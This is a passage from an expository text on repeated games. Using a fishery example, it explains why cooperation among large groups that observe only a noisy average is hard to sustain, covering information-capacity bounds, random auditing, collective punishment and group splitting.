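For the fishery at δ = 0.9, η is 9 × 25/N, or 225/N. (The payoff range fits because a fisher can always secure 0 and never earns more than 1.) Overfishing gains him 0.4 − 1/N, which exceeds η once N is above 565. In many games, nearly myopic play still allows small sacrifices, but here a fisher must give up either almost 0.4 or nothing. So in a group of more than 565, nobody ever restrains in any equilibrium based on the announced average. The simple trigger strategy failed beyond 340, so a more elaborate scheme could at most extend cooperation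 from groups of 340 to groups of 565.

The same calculation applies to an exact count with 10% slips. One fisher can then change the probability of any event by about 1.06/√N, and the limit at δ = 0.9 is about 900 fishers.

Each fisher also remembers his own past catches, which nobody else sees. Pai, Roth and Ullman show that this private knowledge doesn't loosen the bound, provided that every signal remains possible whatever the players do. Someone who has overfished can afterwards act as if he had restrained himself, and the others can learn otherwise only from the public signal. If each player receives a different private signal, the result is slightly weaker, because the players may coordinate through those signals. But such coordination doesn't sustain restraint in the fishery, because overfishing gains a fisher the same amount whatever the others do.

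Extra aggregate information reveals only a little more about any one player. If the fishers see both a noisy price and a noisy catch figure with independent errors, the combination is still differentially private, and its privacy parameters are at most the sums of those for the two figures. Processing the figures afterwards can't loosen this limit on one player's influence.

Pai, Roth and Ullman point out that their theorem also has an upside, since it rules out equilibria of the repeated game that are worse than one-shot play. This doesn't help the fishery, because its one-shot outcome, in which everyone overfishes, is already the worst that can be forced on the fishers.

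### Where the results stop

All these theorems hold patience fixed while the group grows. Roth defends this by treating δ as a trait of the individual, since people may be very patient but don't become more patient because others have joined. That seems right for a fishery that keeps admitting boats. For a fishery of a given size, however, the limit is of little use, and we need the numerical bound. At δ = 0.99 that bound rises from 565 fishers to about 6,200, so a large group of very patient people may still cooperate. But when the average is noisy, each level of patience has its own bound on group size. Sugaya and Wolitzky obtain tighter bounds by letting patience and group size vary together.

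The fishers could try to make up for a weak signal by pooling many seasons before they judge, since a persistent cheat would stand out more clearly in the combined figures. This raises the limit but doesn't remove it. As Sugaya and Wolitzky note for yes-or-no signals, the chance that one player is pivotal for any fixed number of rounds still goes to zero as N grows, and players now give little weight to signals from the distant future.

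The need for noise or continuity is a more serious limitation, because the opposite conclusion holds when the average is exact. Which conclusion applies depends on how large the group is relative to the precision of the measured average. Iijima and Oyama observe that if the population size is fixed and the noise becomes small enough, their model behaves as if people saw the state exactly. In the fishery at δ = 0.9, the trigger strategy works if the survey is accurate to within about 6.7 catches, which is 6.7 percentage points for 100 fishers but 0.07 points for 10,000. A better survey can therefore save an agreement threatened only by measurement error, but not one in which many fishers slip, since the limit of about 900 already assumes a perfect count.

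That limit depends on the slips being independent, though Becker's *On the Number of alpha-Pivotal Players* obtains a somewhat weaker bound on the number of pivotal players that requires only each pair of players to be independent. The limit can fail if everyone slips together. Suppose a storm drives the whole fleet into closed water in one season out of ten, and nobody slips otherwise. The share is then 100% in a good season and 0% in a storm, so a single breach in a good season is as easy to detect as it would be without noise. Most shared shocks are less clear-cut. If the weather raises or lowers all catches by some unpredictable percentage, it acts as a fixed error in the average, and one fisher's weight shrinks like 1/N.

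The theorems also require each player to have little effect on the others. The owner of a trawler that could strip the stock in a single season would have much more to gain from cheating, but his cheating would show up in almost any survey, however many other boats there were.

These results also don't cover a fishery that gets a separate reading for each boat and can respond to each boat separately. Suppose the harbour office publishes a noisy catch figure for every boat by name. A fisher who overfishes changes the probabilities for his own entry by the same amount whether the list has ten names or ten thousand, so ε and γ don't shrink as the fishery grows.

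## How much information per player cooperation requires

A harbour office reporting on a thousand boats can list each boat's catch by name, which takes a thousand entries, or announce only the average, which is a single number. Sugaya and Wolitzky compare such announcements on one scale from information theory, the mathematics of how much a message can convey. They use it to work out how much information a group of a given size and patience needs before its members have any reason to cooperate.

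### Information about two fishers

Suppose two fishers each independently bring in a restrained catch with probability one half. The four possible combinations are equally likely, so finding out whether each catch was restrained takes two bits of information. A bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Now suppose the harbour office announces only how many of the two catches were restrained. Half the time the count is 0 or 2, and a listener knows both catches. The other half it is 1, and he still needs one bit to know whose catch was which. On average he is half a bit short, so the count has given him 1.5 bits out of 2. This average reduction in uncertainty is the mutual information between the catches X and the signal Y:

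I(X;Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log( P(y|x) / P(y) ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of catches x and signals y. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. Sugaya and Wolitzky use natural logarithms, in which one bit is about 0.69.

The count gives half a bit about each fisher alone. The remaining half bit is about the two jointly. Sugaya and Wolitzky give a more extreme case, in which the signal shows only whether the count is odd or even. This signal gives a full bit about the pair but no information about either fisher alone.

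Mutual information depends on how the fishers behave, and channel capacity, C, is its maximum over all possible behaviours. For two fishers and an exact count, mutual information is highest when counts of 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, so C is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. C depends only on the slips and on what the office announces, so a limit stated in terms of C holds for every strategy the fishers might adopt.

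### The average, per head

A signal's capacity in bits can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of values it can take. An exact count among N fishers can take N + 1 values, so it carries at most log₂(N + 1) bits. If a survey's announced share can be off by up to two percentage points either way, listeners can reliably tell apart at most 26 levels (0%, 4%, 8% and so on up to 100%). The survey then carries at most log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, whether the fishery has a hundred boats or a million.

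| Fishers (N) | Most an exact count can carry | Per fisher | Per fisher, if the share is off by up to 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 bits | 0.35 bits | 0.35 bits |
| 100 | 6.7 bits | 0.067 bits | 0.047 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.010 bits | 0.0047 bits |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 0.0013 bits | 0.00047 bits |

A list of catches by name can carry up to one bit per fisher, however large the group. For ten fishers, the survey does as well as the exact count because the possible averages are ten percentage points apart.

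### Why little information leads to myopic play

Sugaya and Wolitzky's first theorem turns these figures into a limit on cooperation. Suppose that players slip independently, and that each possible result has a probability of at least π whatever the player intends. Suppose also that no player's payoff varies by more than ū. Then in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player gains by abandoning alone), the average gain that players forgo by not doing what pays best in the current round is at most

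ε = √( δ/(1−δ) × C/N ) × κ(π) × ū, where κ(π) = √2 × (1 − 2π)/π

and C is in natural logarithms. The average runs over all players and all rounds, with later rounds counting for less. If (1−δ)N/C is large, ε is small and play is nearly myopic.

If the set of possible signals is fixed, patience, measured by 1/(1−δ), must therefore grow at least in proportion to N. Sugaya and Wolitzky say this negative result applies to signals such as the level of exploitation of a common-pool resource, a market price, and a team's output. If patience is fixed instead, the information must grow in proportion to N.

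The proof first bounds the influence of a single player. A fisher affects the announced figure only through his own catch, so if his decision to overfish greatly changed the probabilities of different announced figures, the figure would have to carry a lot of information about that catch. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that his influence, defined below, is at most κ(π)² times the mutual information between his catch and the announced figure.

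The next step is to add this information up over the players. When slips are independent, the amounts that a signal carries about each fisher separately can't sum to more than it carries about all of them together, which is at most C. In the two-fisher example, the separate amounts summed to 1 bit, while the signal carried 1.5 bits about both together. On average, a signal therefore carries at most C/N about each fisher. This limit requires independence, because if one storm hits every boat, a single bit about the storm gives information about everyone's catch. If the noise is independent only between groups of K players, such as the crews of different harbours, the limit holds with KC in place of C.

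The last step bounds how much incentive a patient group can create from a given amount of influence. Sugaya and Wolitzky take this bound from their earlier paper, which gives much sharper numbers for the fishery than the theorem does.

The theorem gives a weak bound. With 10% slips, κ is 11.3, and a fisher's expected payoff ranges over about 1.12. At δ = 0.9 and with an exact count, the theorem rules out permanent restraint only in groups of more than about 170,000. The bound is weak because the proof allows for the possibility that all the information in a count concerns individuals. When 1,000 fishers all mean to restrain, the exact count carries about 5.3 bits, but the amounts it carries about each fisher separately sum to only 0.7 bits, and that sum stays the same as N grows. The theorem is therefore a better guide to how the information requirement grows than to the group size at which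 it starts to rule out restraint.

It also limits only the average over players, so a group can cooperate with little information if few of its members are tempted to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller who chooses the quality of a product and many buyers who decide whether to buy it. Unlike in the fishery, where everyone is tempted, only the seller can gain by cheating, so a signal about the seller alone can sustain good quality for any number of buyers.

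### How patient the fishers would have to be

The earlier result comes from Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*. For any equilibrium and any way a player might deviate,

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals:

χ² = Σ (p(y) − p′(y))² / p(y),

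where p(y) is the probability of signal y if the player complies and p′(y) its probability if he deviates. A signal makes a good basis for penalties if it is much more likely after a breach than after compliance, and χ² is large when the two sets of probabilities differ in this way.

The weight of all future seasons together, δ/(1−δ), is 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99. Because of the square root, this weight must quadruple to double the incentive a group can create. The future stakes grow in proportion to δ/(1−δ), but they have to deter breaches in many seasons at once. If a group let everything depend on this season's conduct, it would create a strong incentive now, but little would then depend on conduct next season.

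Sugaya and Wolitzky illustrate this with periodic reviews. Suppose a group reviews a player's record every T rounds and then decides how to treat him. A more patient group can wait longer between reviews, and the reward at stake grows in proportion to T. But the number of bad signals over T rounds has a standard deviation proportional to √T, so the probability that any one round changes the verdict shrinks like 1/√T. The incentive in each round is the reward multiplied by this probability, so it grows like √T.

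Deterring a breach in a given round requires the player's future payoff to vary with that round's signal, and to vary more if the temptation is large or the signal is weak. This variation accumulates from round to round, but the total is limited by how much the player's actual payoffs can vary. The proof obtains the bound by adding up the required variation over all rounds.

In the fishery with 10% slips and an exact count, a fisher who switches to overfishing lowers the expected count by 0.8. The count's variance is 0.09N. The detectability of his breach is the square of the shift divided by the variance, 0.64/(0.09N), or about 7.11/N. His gain is 0.32. Nobody's expected payoff varies by more than 1.12, from −0.26 for a fisher who restrains alone to 0.86 for one who overfishes alone. Using this range in place of the standard deviation of his payoff gives

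0.32 ≤ √( δ/(1−δ) × 7.11/N ) × 1.12, or equivalently δ/(1−δ) ≥ 0.0115N.

With 1,000 fishers, δ/(1−δ) must be at least 11.5, so δ must be at least 0.92. With 10,000, the ratio must be at least 115, so δ must be at least about 0.991.

These figures are still too lenient, because payoffs in a well-kept fishery vary much less than that. Let x be the share of seasons in which fishers mean to restrain, with later seasons counting for less. The average fisher's payoff variance is then at most 0.48² × x(1−x), which is its value if everyone alternates together between restraint and overfishing. He can breach only in seasons when he would otherwise restrain, so his gain is 0.32x and the detectability is 7.11x/N. Putting these into the bound gives

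N ≤ 16 × δ/(1−δ) × (1−x).

So restraint is impossible unless δ/(1−δ) exceeds about N/16. For fishers to restrain in nine seasons out of ten, the threshold is ten times higher. At δ = 0.9, any restraint requires a group of at most 144 fishers, whereas the limit from the privacy argument, which looked at each season separately, was about 900. At δ = 0.99, the new limit is about 1,580, and the limit from the privacy argument is more than 100,000.

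Cooperation requires more patience if the announced share also has a survey error. If that error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point, it adds an error to the count, and the variance of this added error grows with N². In a large fishery, the patience required therefore grows with N² too.

| Fishers (N) | Lowest δ/(1−δ) for any restraint, exact count | The same, with a survey error of one point |
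|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 131 |
| 10,000 | 625 | 7,570 |

If a season is a year, 1,000 fishers with an exact count can sustain cooperation only if they discount the future by at most 1.6% a year. For 10,000 fishers with the imperfect survey, the limit is about 0.013%, and very few people plan that far ahead, even for their grandchildren.

Long reviews would take a similar amount of time. Suppose one of N = 1,000 fishers overfishes every season and the group pools its counts. After T seasons he has lowered the total by 0.8T, while chance variation has a standard deviation of 0.3√(NT). The shortfall he causes reaches two standard deviations only after about 560 seasons.

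These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The bound applies to what a neutral mediator could achieve by receiving every signal and advising each fisher privately, so it assumes that the group makes the best possible use of its information. A group that can only punish everyone together needs far more patience.

### Checking a few boats at random

Sugaya and Wolitzky's second theorem shows that a group can come close to the limit in their first. It covers groups that receive a separate public signal about each player, such as those from random auditing. If inspectors check each boat with probability q and announce whose catch they found, the signal carries at most q bits per fisher. If (1−δ) × log N / q is small enough, the fishers can sustain almost any outcome that everyone prefers to myopic play.

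In terms of capacity, cooperation is impossible when (1−δ)N/C is very large, and possible under auditing when (1−δ)N × log N/C is very small. The two expressions differ only by the factor log N, which doubles as a group grows from a thousand members to a million. The theorem describes only the limit, so it doesn't give the exact number of inspections needed for a particular fishery.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof divides the game into blocks of rounds, with the length of a block proportional to 1/(1−δ). During a block, each player has a score that rises or falls with the signals about his own conduct, and the group treats him better or worse in the next block depending on that score. Nobody can affect another player's score. Over a long block, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, but occasionally a run of luck pushes one player's score so far that the next block can't fully make up for it.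 That player then no longer has an incentive to cooperate, and the others have to change their behaviour as well. With N players, there are N chances for this to happen in each block, and the factor log N is needed to make all of them unlikely.

This can take little checking. Suppose a fisher loses 10 units, through a fine or worse treatment later, if an inspector finds him with an overfished catch. If inspectors check him with probability q, intending to overfish adds q × 0.8 × 10, or 8q, to his expected loss. This exceeds his gain of 0.32 if q is above 4%. A rate of 5% leaves some margin and means about 50 inspections a season for 1,000 fishers and 500 for 10,000. The number of inspections per fisher stays the same as N grows.

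Honest fishers are sometimes penalized too, because an inspector can't distinguish a slip from a deliberate breach. At a rate of 5%, inspectors catch about five well-meaning fishers out of 1,000 each season, and the penalties take an average of 0.05 a season out of each fisher's 0.54. If the penalty is a fine that goes back to the group, the group as a whole loses nothing.

Harsher penalties allow fewer inspections, but a fisher can lose only so much. At δ = 0.9, his whole future in a cooperating fishery is worth 0.54 × 9, or 4.86, so a penalty of 10 would have to include something he already owns, such as his boat. If the worst the group can do is expel him, it must inspect him with a probability of at least 8%. The gain from cheating must also stay limited as the group grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that their second theorem therefore fails for price-cutting firms like those in the cartel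 example if the market grows with the number of firms.

The 2023 bound can be used to compare inspecting boats with observing the average catch. Inspecting each boat with probability q gives a breach a detectability of 7.11q, and an exact count of the fishery's total catch gives 7.11/N. By this measure, an exact count is equivalent to inspecting one randomly chosen boat a season, however many boats there are. With the survey error of one percentage point, the count is equivalent to about half an inspection a season for 1,000 boats, and about one inspection every twelve seasons for 10,000 boats.

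### What a fisher's own catch adds

Each fisher knows his own state as well as the average. His state adds nothing to the group's information if others could work it out from the announced average and what he was supposed to do. Knowing it may still help him interpret the average, for example by subtracting his own catch from an exact count. But with 1,000 fishers, the slips of 998 others still obscure what any other fisher did, and knowing his own state makes a breach only about 0.1% more detectable to him.

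A player's own action can also change how much he learns from a signal. Suppose two fishers see only whether the stock is low at the end of the season. The probability that it is low is 20% if both showed restraint, 30% if one overfished and 90% if both did. If a fisher showed restraint, a low stock is 1.5 times as likely when his partner overfished as when his partner didn't, but if he overfished himself, it is three times as likely. A fisher can therefore get stronger evidence about his partner by occasionally overfishing. He can then punish his partner only after seasons in which he himself overfished.

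Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, studied strategies that depend on a player's own past actions as well as on public signals, whereas most earlier work had considered only strategies based on the public signals. They found that players using these strategies can sometimes make better use of their information and achieve more efficient results. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player moves between two states of mind. He can't see the other player's state, but he doesn't need to, because what is best for him doesn't depend on it. Obara (2000), in *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, had found a similar improvement in a partnership with only two possible public signals.

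The improvement depends on players randomizing their actions. Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi (2008), in *Optimal Sharing Rules in Repeated Partnerships*, modelled two partners who see only whether their joint work succeeded. They point out that if players never randomize, strategies based on the public signals alone can produce the same results as any others. When everybody's action is predictable, a player who followed the plan gets no new information from remembering his own action.

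Sugaya and Wolitzky's bounds on cooperation in large groups still apply, because they hold for every Nash equilibrium, including those in which players use their own past actions.

Unlike his action, a fisher's catch also includes his slip, which nobody else sees and the average barely reflects. If the fishers tell one another their catches, the group can have as much as one bit of information per fisher. A culprit would otherwise lie about his catch, but a group with an exact count can give him a reason to tell the truth.

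Suppose every fisher reports his catch before the harbour office announces the exact count. Anyone who reports overfishing pays a penalty of 0.5, and if the reports don't add up to the count, everyone overfishes from then on. Choosing to overfish raises a fisher's chance of paying the penalty by 80 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.4, which outweighs his gain of 0.32. If he lies to avoid the penalty while the others are honest, the reports are certain not to match the count. At δ = 0.9, he saves 0.5 but loses future cooperation worth about 3.9. So in theory, honest reports and an exact count can sustain restraint in a group of any size, even though a tenth of the fishers slip every season. The earlier limits for an exact count with slips apply when fishers don't report their catches.

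This scheme is fragile because it needs error-free reports as well as an exact count. If each fisher misreports by mistake once in a hundred seasons, about ten of 1,000 reports are wrong in a typical season. The group then has to tolerate mismatches, and one lie becomes as hard to notice as one breach was. In their 2023 paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky give a tighter version of their bound for players who must report their own private signals. A player who deviates can choose the false report that best hides the deviation, so his private information helps detect it only to the extent that other signals would contradict such a report.

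In a related theory by Awaya and Krishna, players exchange private signals that are correlated with one another. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) stress that the theory relies on people being able to infer from the correlation what others did, which is hard to take for granted even if everybody tells the truth.

*Approximate efficiency in repeated games with side-payments and correlated signals* (Chan and Zhang, 2016) shows that knowing one's own payoff can be enough for nearly efficient cooperation. The players can talk and make payments to each other, and deviations need not be statistically detectable. The result requires that there is a single efficient outcome, that every signal is possible whatever the players do, and that the players are sufficiently patient. It applies to a given group and does not establish how much more patient players must be in a larger one.

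A player's own state adds much more information if it reveals something about particular neighbours. Suppose each fisher moors next to a different, randomly chosen boat every season and sees its catch. A fishery of N boats then produces up to N bits a season, or up to one bit per fisher, however large the fishery is. Game theorists call this arrangement random matching, and Sugaya and Wolitzky's first theorem implies no special obstacle for large groups under it. The same is true of ratings on eBay and Airbnb, where each seller or host has a separate score.

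But these observations are scattered. The fisher who saw a breach may not moor next to the culprit again for a thousand seasons, and until he tells others, nobody else has a reason to treat the culprit differently. Sugaya and Wolitzky treat this as a separate problem from a lack of information. In an earlier model of random matching, they found that the members of a society could together learn enough in one round to identify all the bad members, but could sustain cooperation only if the news spread fast enough.

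## Punishing everyone when the culprit is unknown

Fishers who see only the average can respond when it is low, but they don't know whom to punish. How much this hurts them depends on whether the average contains any hint of who was responsible, and on whether the group can harm some of its members without harming all of them.

### Telling one culprit from another

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, worked out what a noisy public signal must reveal for patient players to cooperate. Their central condition, identifiability, requires some pattern of play at which no deviation by one player gives the public outcomes the same probabilities as a deviation by another.

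The fishery fails this test when everyone restrains their catch. Suppose 1,000 fishers all mean to restrain and each slips with probability 10%, so the expected number of restrained catches is 900. If fisher A decides to overfish, the expected number falls to 899.2 and the probabilities of the possible counts shift. They shift in exactly the same way if fisher B overfishes instead, so even a perfect record of the counts over many seasons would not show which of the two overfished.

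Identifiability matters because it lets a group punish without waste. The *Erratum* to the 1994 paper repairs a proof concerning this step. If a pattern of play is enforceable and the signal distinguishes every pair of players, the group can enforce it by transferring future payoffs between players while keeping a weighted total fixed. For example, after a signal that points to player A, A's future payoff falls and player B's rises. If the signal points equally to both, the group can't tell who should compensate whom.

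The condition has to hold for only one pattern of play, though, and the players may randomize. According to the summary *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), one suitable pattern is enough for patient players to sustain outcomes that all of them prefer to one-shot play. The fishery has such patterns. In one, A is meant to restrain every season, while B tosses a coin each season to decide. The expected count falls by 0.4 if A secretly starts tossing a coin too, and by the same amount if B secretly overfishes every season. But the variance of the count is 90.32 after A's breach, which adds a coin toss, and 90.00 after B's, which removes one.

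In principle, then, an exact count can separate the two culprits, and a fixed number of fishers can use it if they are patient enough. But telling these two variances apart with reasonable confidence by comparing the spread of the counts would take more than 600,000 seasons. Like other folk theorems for a fixed group, this one does not show that so many seasons are needed.

### Price wars without a cheat

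A group that can't tell which member defected can still punish all of them. In Green and Porter's cartel, the firms restrict output until the market price falls below an agreed trigger price. They then compete for a fixed number of periods, which looks like a price war to an outsider, before restricting output again.

The model assumes that firms choose only how much to produce. They can't divide the market by region or sell different products, so they couldn't single out a firm for punishment even if they suspected it. Green and Porter contrast this with cartels that assign each firm a territory or take turns winning contracts. Everyone in such a cartel would notice if a firm sold in another's territory or bid out of turn, so no firm tries it and the punishment never happens.

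With a noisy price, punishment does happen, because demand sometimes falls by itself and the firms then start a price war although nobody has cheated. They know this, since each can work out that the others had no reason to cheat. Like the salmon fleets in Laukkanen's model, they have to punish anyway, because otherwise the threat would no longer deter cheating.

In the fishery, suppose ten fishers with δ = 0.9 see an exact count of overfished catches, and each slips 10% of the time. Whenever three or more catches are overfished, everyone overfishes for the next eight seasons as punishment. Even if all ten mean to restrain themselves, slips trigger the punishment in 7% of seasons. If one fisher means to overfish, the chance rises to 21%. He loses 1.81 in present value from each punishment, so the increased risk gives him an expected loss of 0.25, just above his 0.24 gain from overfishing.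 A seven-season punishment would be too short to deter him.

No one ever breaks the agreement, but cooperation lasts only about 14 seasons on average before an eight-season war interrupts it, so the fishers spend roughly 36% of their seasons overfishing.

Green and Porter drew a lesson for antitrust policy from the same pattern. In their model, recurrent price wars sustain collusion, whereas economists had often taken them as evidence that firms kept trying and failing to collude, and hence that the market needed no intervention.

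### The tail test

Sugaya and Wolitzky's third theorem shows how poorly collective punishment works as a group grows. It covers what they call co-linear equilibria, in which players' expected future payoffs always move in fixed proportion to one another. In the standard case, everyone's expected future payoff rises or falls by the same amount. The theorem also covers a group divided into two permanent camps, one of which gains whenever the other loses.

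When everyone's future payoffs rise and fall together, the best way to use the count of restrained catches is a tail test. If the count falls below a threshold, the group imposes its harshest penalty on everybody, and otherwise it does nothing. A single threshold works best because the lower the count, the more likely it is after a breach compared with when there is no breach.

Let P be what the penalty costs each fisher in present value. Let f be the chance that one catch decides the outcome of the test, and F the chance that the group fails the test when everyone means to restrain. Overfishing gains a fisher about 0.32 and changes his catch with probability 0.8, so deterring him requires

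0.8 × f × P ≥ 0.32, or equivalently f × P ≥ 0.4.

But the penalty also falls on the group by accident. Cooperation is worth 0.48 a season to each fisher, and if false alarms cost more than that on average, the fishers would do better to overfish from the start. So

F × P ≤ 0.48.

Dividing the first condition by the second eliminates the penalty and leaves f/F ≥ 0.83, so the chance that one catch is decisive must be at least 83% of the chance of a false alarm.

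In a large group, that holds only far out in the tail. The count is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 0.3√N. If the threshold lies z standard deviations below the expected count, then f is about φ(z)/(0.3√N), where φ is the height of the normal curve, and F is the area under the curve beyond z. For large z, φ(z) is about z times that area, so f/F is about z/(0.3√N). The threshold must therefore lie at least about 0.25√N standard deviations, or 0.075N catches, below the expected count. Whatever the size of the fishery, the share of restrained catches has to fall from the expected 90% to about 82.5% before the group may punish.

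That can happen by chance in a small group but almost never does in a large one, so one fisher's catch almost never matters, and only an enormous penalty could make him care. The penalty can't exceed 0.48 × δ/(1−δ), the value of all future cooperation. The table gives the least patience that satisfies both conditions, accounting for false alarms, which also reduce what the fishers have to lose. It uses exact binomial probabilities because the normal approximation is inaccurate this far from the mean.

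| Fishers (N) | Group punishes if restrained catches fall below | Chance of a false alarm in a season | Lowest 1/(1−δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 26% | 4 |
| 100 | 83 | 1% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 826 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 | 8,251 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹⁶ | 10¹¹⁸ |

If a season is a year, 1,000 fishers would have to plan over a horizon more than ten thousand times the age of the universe. Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof caps the expected penalty more loosely, at the full range of payoffs in the game, which is 1.12 in the fishery. Even with that cap, 10,000 fishers would need 1/(1−δ) to be about 10²⁴. They show that, in general, patience must grow almost exponentially with N.

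Better monitoring doesn't help, because the theorem doesn't depend on channel capacity. It would hold even if the harbour office published every catch by name, since the fishers would still use the list only to decide whether to punish everyone.

Unlimited patience doesn't eliminate the loss from collective punishment either. The most efficient test triggers punishment only when no fisher brings in a restrained catch, which is nine times as likely after a breach. Deterring a gain of 0.32 this way lowers each fisher's average earnings by 0.32/8 = 0.04 a season, from 0.54 without punishment to about 0.50. With 1,000 fishers, the test would trigger punishment by chance once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ seasons, and the penalty would have to be correspondingly large.

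### Two firms and a noisy price

A small group can have the same trouble if its members react quickly to noisy information. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, studied two firms that see a price that depends on their total output plus noise. They found that as the time between production decisions shrinks to zero, the most the firms can earn falls to what they would earn without colluding.

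Shorter periods make collusion harder even though each firm can respond to a cheat sooner, because each period contains less information. If the firms decide four times as often, the gain from cheating in one period falls to a quarter. The chance of a false alarm in each period falls only to about half, so false alarms become about twice as frequent per year. As periods get even shorter, price wars eventually cancel out all the gains from collusion. Sugaya and Wolitzky trace this to the same tail test, which requires patience to grow exponentially with the variance of the noise, but in the two-firm model patience grows only in proportion to the variance.

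The firms fail to collude even though they can easily see whether collusion is working. In one of Sannikov and Skrzypacz's simulations, the price at any moment shows whether the firms are restricting output. But a firm decides how much to produce from moment to moment, and although the price clearly shows the usual level of output, it is a poor guide to what a firm did in the last few moments.

One example from practice is the cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed. Its members first set a target price and watched the market. When the price fell, the European firms blamed the American firm ADM, which was overproducing, but ADM's representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". The cartel responded by having a trade association collect each company's output every month, rather than by threatening a price war. A company that had sold more than its allotment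 had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. This replaced a collective signal, the market price, with individual ones, and the penalty moved money between the members instead of destroying it.

### Does an average force collective punishment?

Sugaya and Wolitzky's third theorem restricts how a group punishes, not what it sees. The exponential figures therefore don't automatically apply to a group that sees only the average, because such a group doesn't have to punish everyone together. Fishers who see only the count, for example, could agree that a low count will hurt some of them and benefit others.

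The inference is nearly right when every fisher restrains. A breach by any of them then changes the probabilities of the counts in the same way, and that change must lower the expected value of each fisher's future by at least 0.32. Averaging these N conditions shows that the group's average must also fall by at least 0.32. Transfers between fishers cancel out in the average, so a low count has to make the group as a whole poorer. The figures in the table therefore apply to any agreement, however unequal its penalties, if it begins with everyone restraining and gives the group the highest average payoff it can sustain. Sannikov and Skrzypacz add up the conditions for their two firms in the same way, but the extension to N fishers is in neither paper.

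The argument fails if the fishers don't all restrain at once. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 are on duty and restrain, while the other 200 have the season off and may overfish. For every overfished catch above the expected number, each fisher on duty gives up future seasons off worth 0.4, and each of the 200 receives seasons off worth 1.6. The total stays the same (800 × 0.4 = 200 × 1.6). A fisher on duty who breaches adds 0.8 overfished catches on average and so loses 0.32, which cancels his gain. The 200 would like the count to be high, but they are already overfishing and can't raise it further.

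This scheme still doesn't identify the culprit, so it punishes 799 innocent people along with him. But it destroys no value, and because the fishers rotate between the two roles, their future payoffs don't move along one line, so the third theorem doesn't apply.

The scheme works only if fishers are very patient. The count of 1,000 catches typically differs from its expected value by nine or ten, so an off-duty fisher would typically gain or lose about 15 in a single season. At δ = 0.99, all his expected income from the fishery is worth only about 44. A few unlucky seasons could leave the scheme nothing more to take from him, and he would then have no reason to restrain his fishing.

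It also requires that an off-duty fisher can't lower the count any further. Sannikov and Skrzypacz consider a similar arrangement in which two firms take turns as the monopolist. A low price would extend the current monopolist's turn, to deter the idle firm from producing secretly. But firms in their model can produce any quantity, so the monopolist overproduces to push the price down. The scheme fails, and they prove that no other unequal treatment or payment based on the price can make collusion work. A fishery whose boats have no effective limit on their catch would be open to the same manipulation.

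How much patience turn-taking needs in a large fishery is an open question. With an exact count and 10% slips, every scheme needs δ/(1−δ) to exceed about N/16, and the tail test works at the exponential figures in the table, so the true requirement lies somewhere between the two. Sugaya and Wolitzky's positive result relies on a separate signal about each player, and they write that they don't know whether it extends to other signals. They conjecture that a weaker version holds if the signal can distinguish any two players' deviations, but a count can't distinguish between deviations by two fishers who are both on duty.

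### Averages for smaller groups

A large fishery can avoid much of the problem by splitting into smaller groups. Suppose 10,000 fishers form 100 groups of 100, the harbour office announces a separate count for each group, and only a group with a low count suffers. Each fisher's catch then has to be noticeable among 100 catches instead of 10,000.

| Fishers per group | Counts to announce for 10,000 fishers | Lowest 1/(1−δ) |
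|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10¹¹⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 100 | 580 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 6 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2 |

For these figures, we again assume that a penalty can take at most 0.48 a season from each group member. The figure for groups of 100 is slightly higher than the 500 for a separate fishery of 100, because a fisher in a larger fishery bears less of the damage from his own breach.

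Most of the improvement comes well before the office monitors every boat. At δ = 0.9, groups of ten could sustain restraint with an average payoff of about 0.38 a season, although false alarms would still keep it well below 0.54. The fishers also don't need to know which member of a group overfished.

However, someone has to be able to punish one group without punishing the others. If all 10,000 fish the same water, a group can't punish itself by overfishing. When 100 fishers switch to overfishing, the fishery's share of restrained catches falls by less than one percentage point, while each of the 100 saves 0.32, so they would gain from the switch. Dividing the fishery up therefore requires either separate waters, such as one bay for each group, or an authority that can close the season for some boats and leave it open for the rest.

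In *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action*, Bendor and Mookherjee (1987) modelled collective action as a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players. They asked whether people could manage without a central enforcer by cooperating as long as others did. Such reciprocity helps if everyone can perfectly monitor how individual choices affect the group's payoff, but it is much less effective when monitoring is uncertain. Their alternative is a federated structure, in which members of small units hold one another to the agreement and a centre adds rewards or penalties.

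A later comment, *The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action*, corrects a mathematical error in Bendor and Mookherjee's model, and the correction favours centralization. They had overlooked that when a headquarters detects and replaces untalented members, the group gradually improves, which gives the remaining members more reason to work. This advantage depends on being able to choose members, which a village whose families have fished the same bay for generations usually can't do.

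### Fishers who never cooperate

Even if all the fishers can see every catch and whose it was, they may still fail to cooperate if a few of them would overfish no matter what. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) studied large groups in which each player independently has a small chance of being such a "bad apple".

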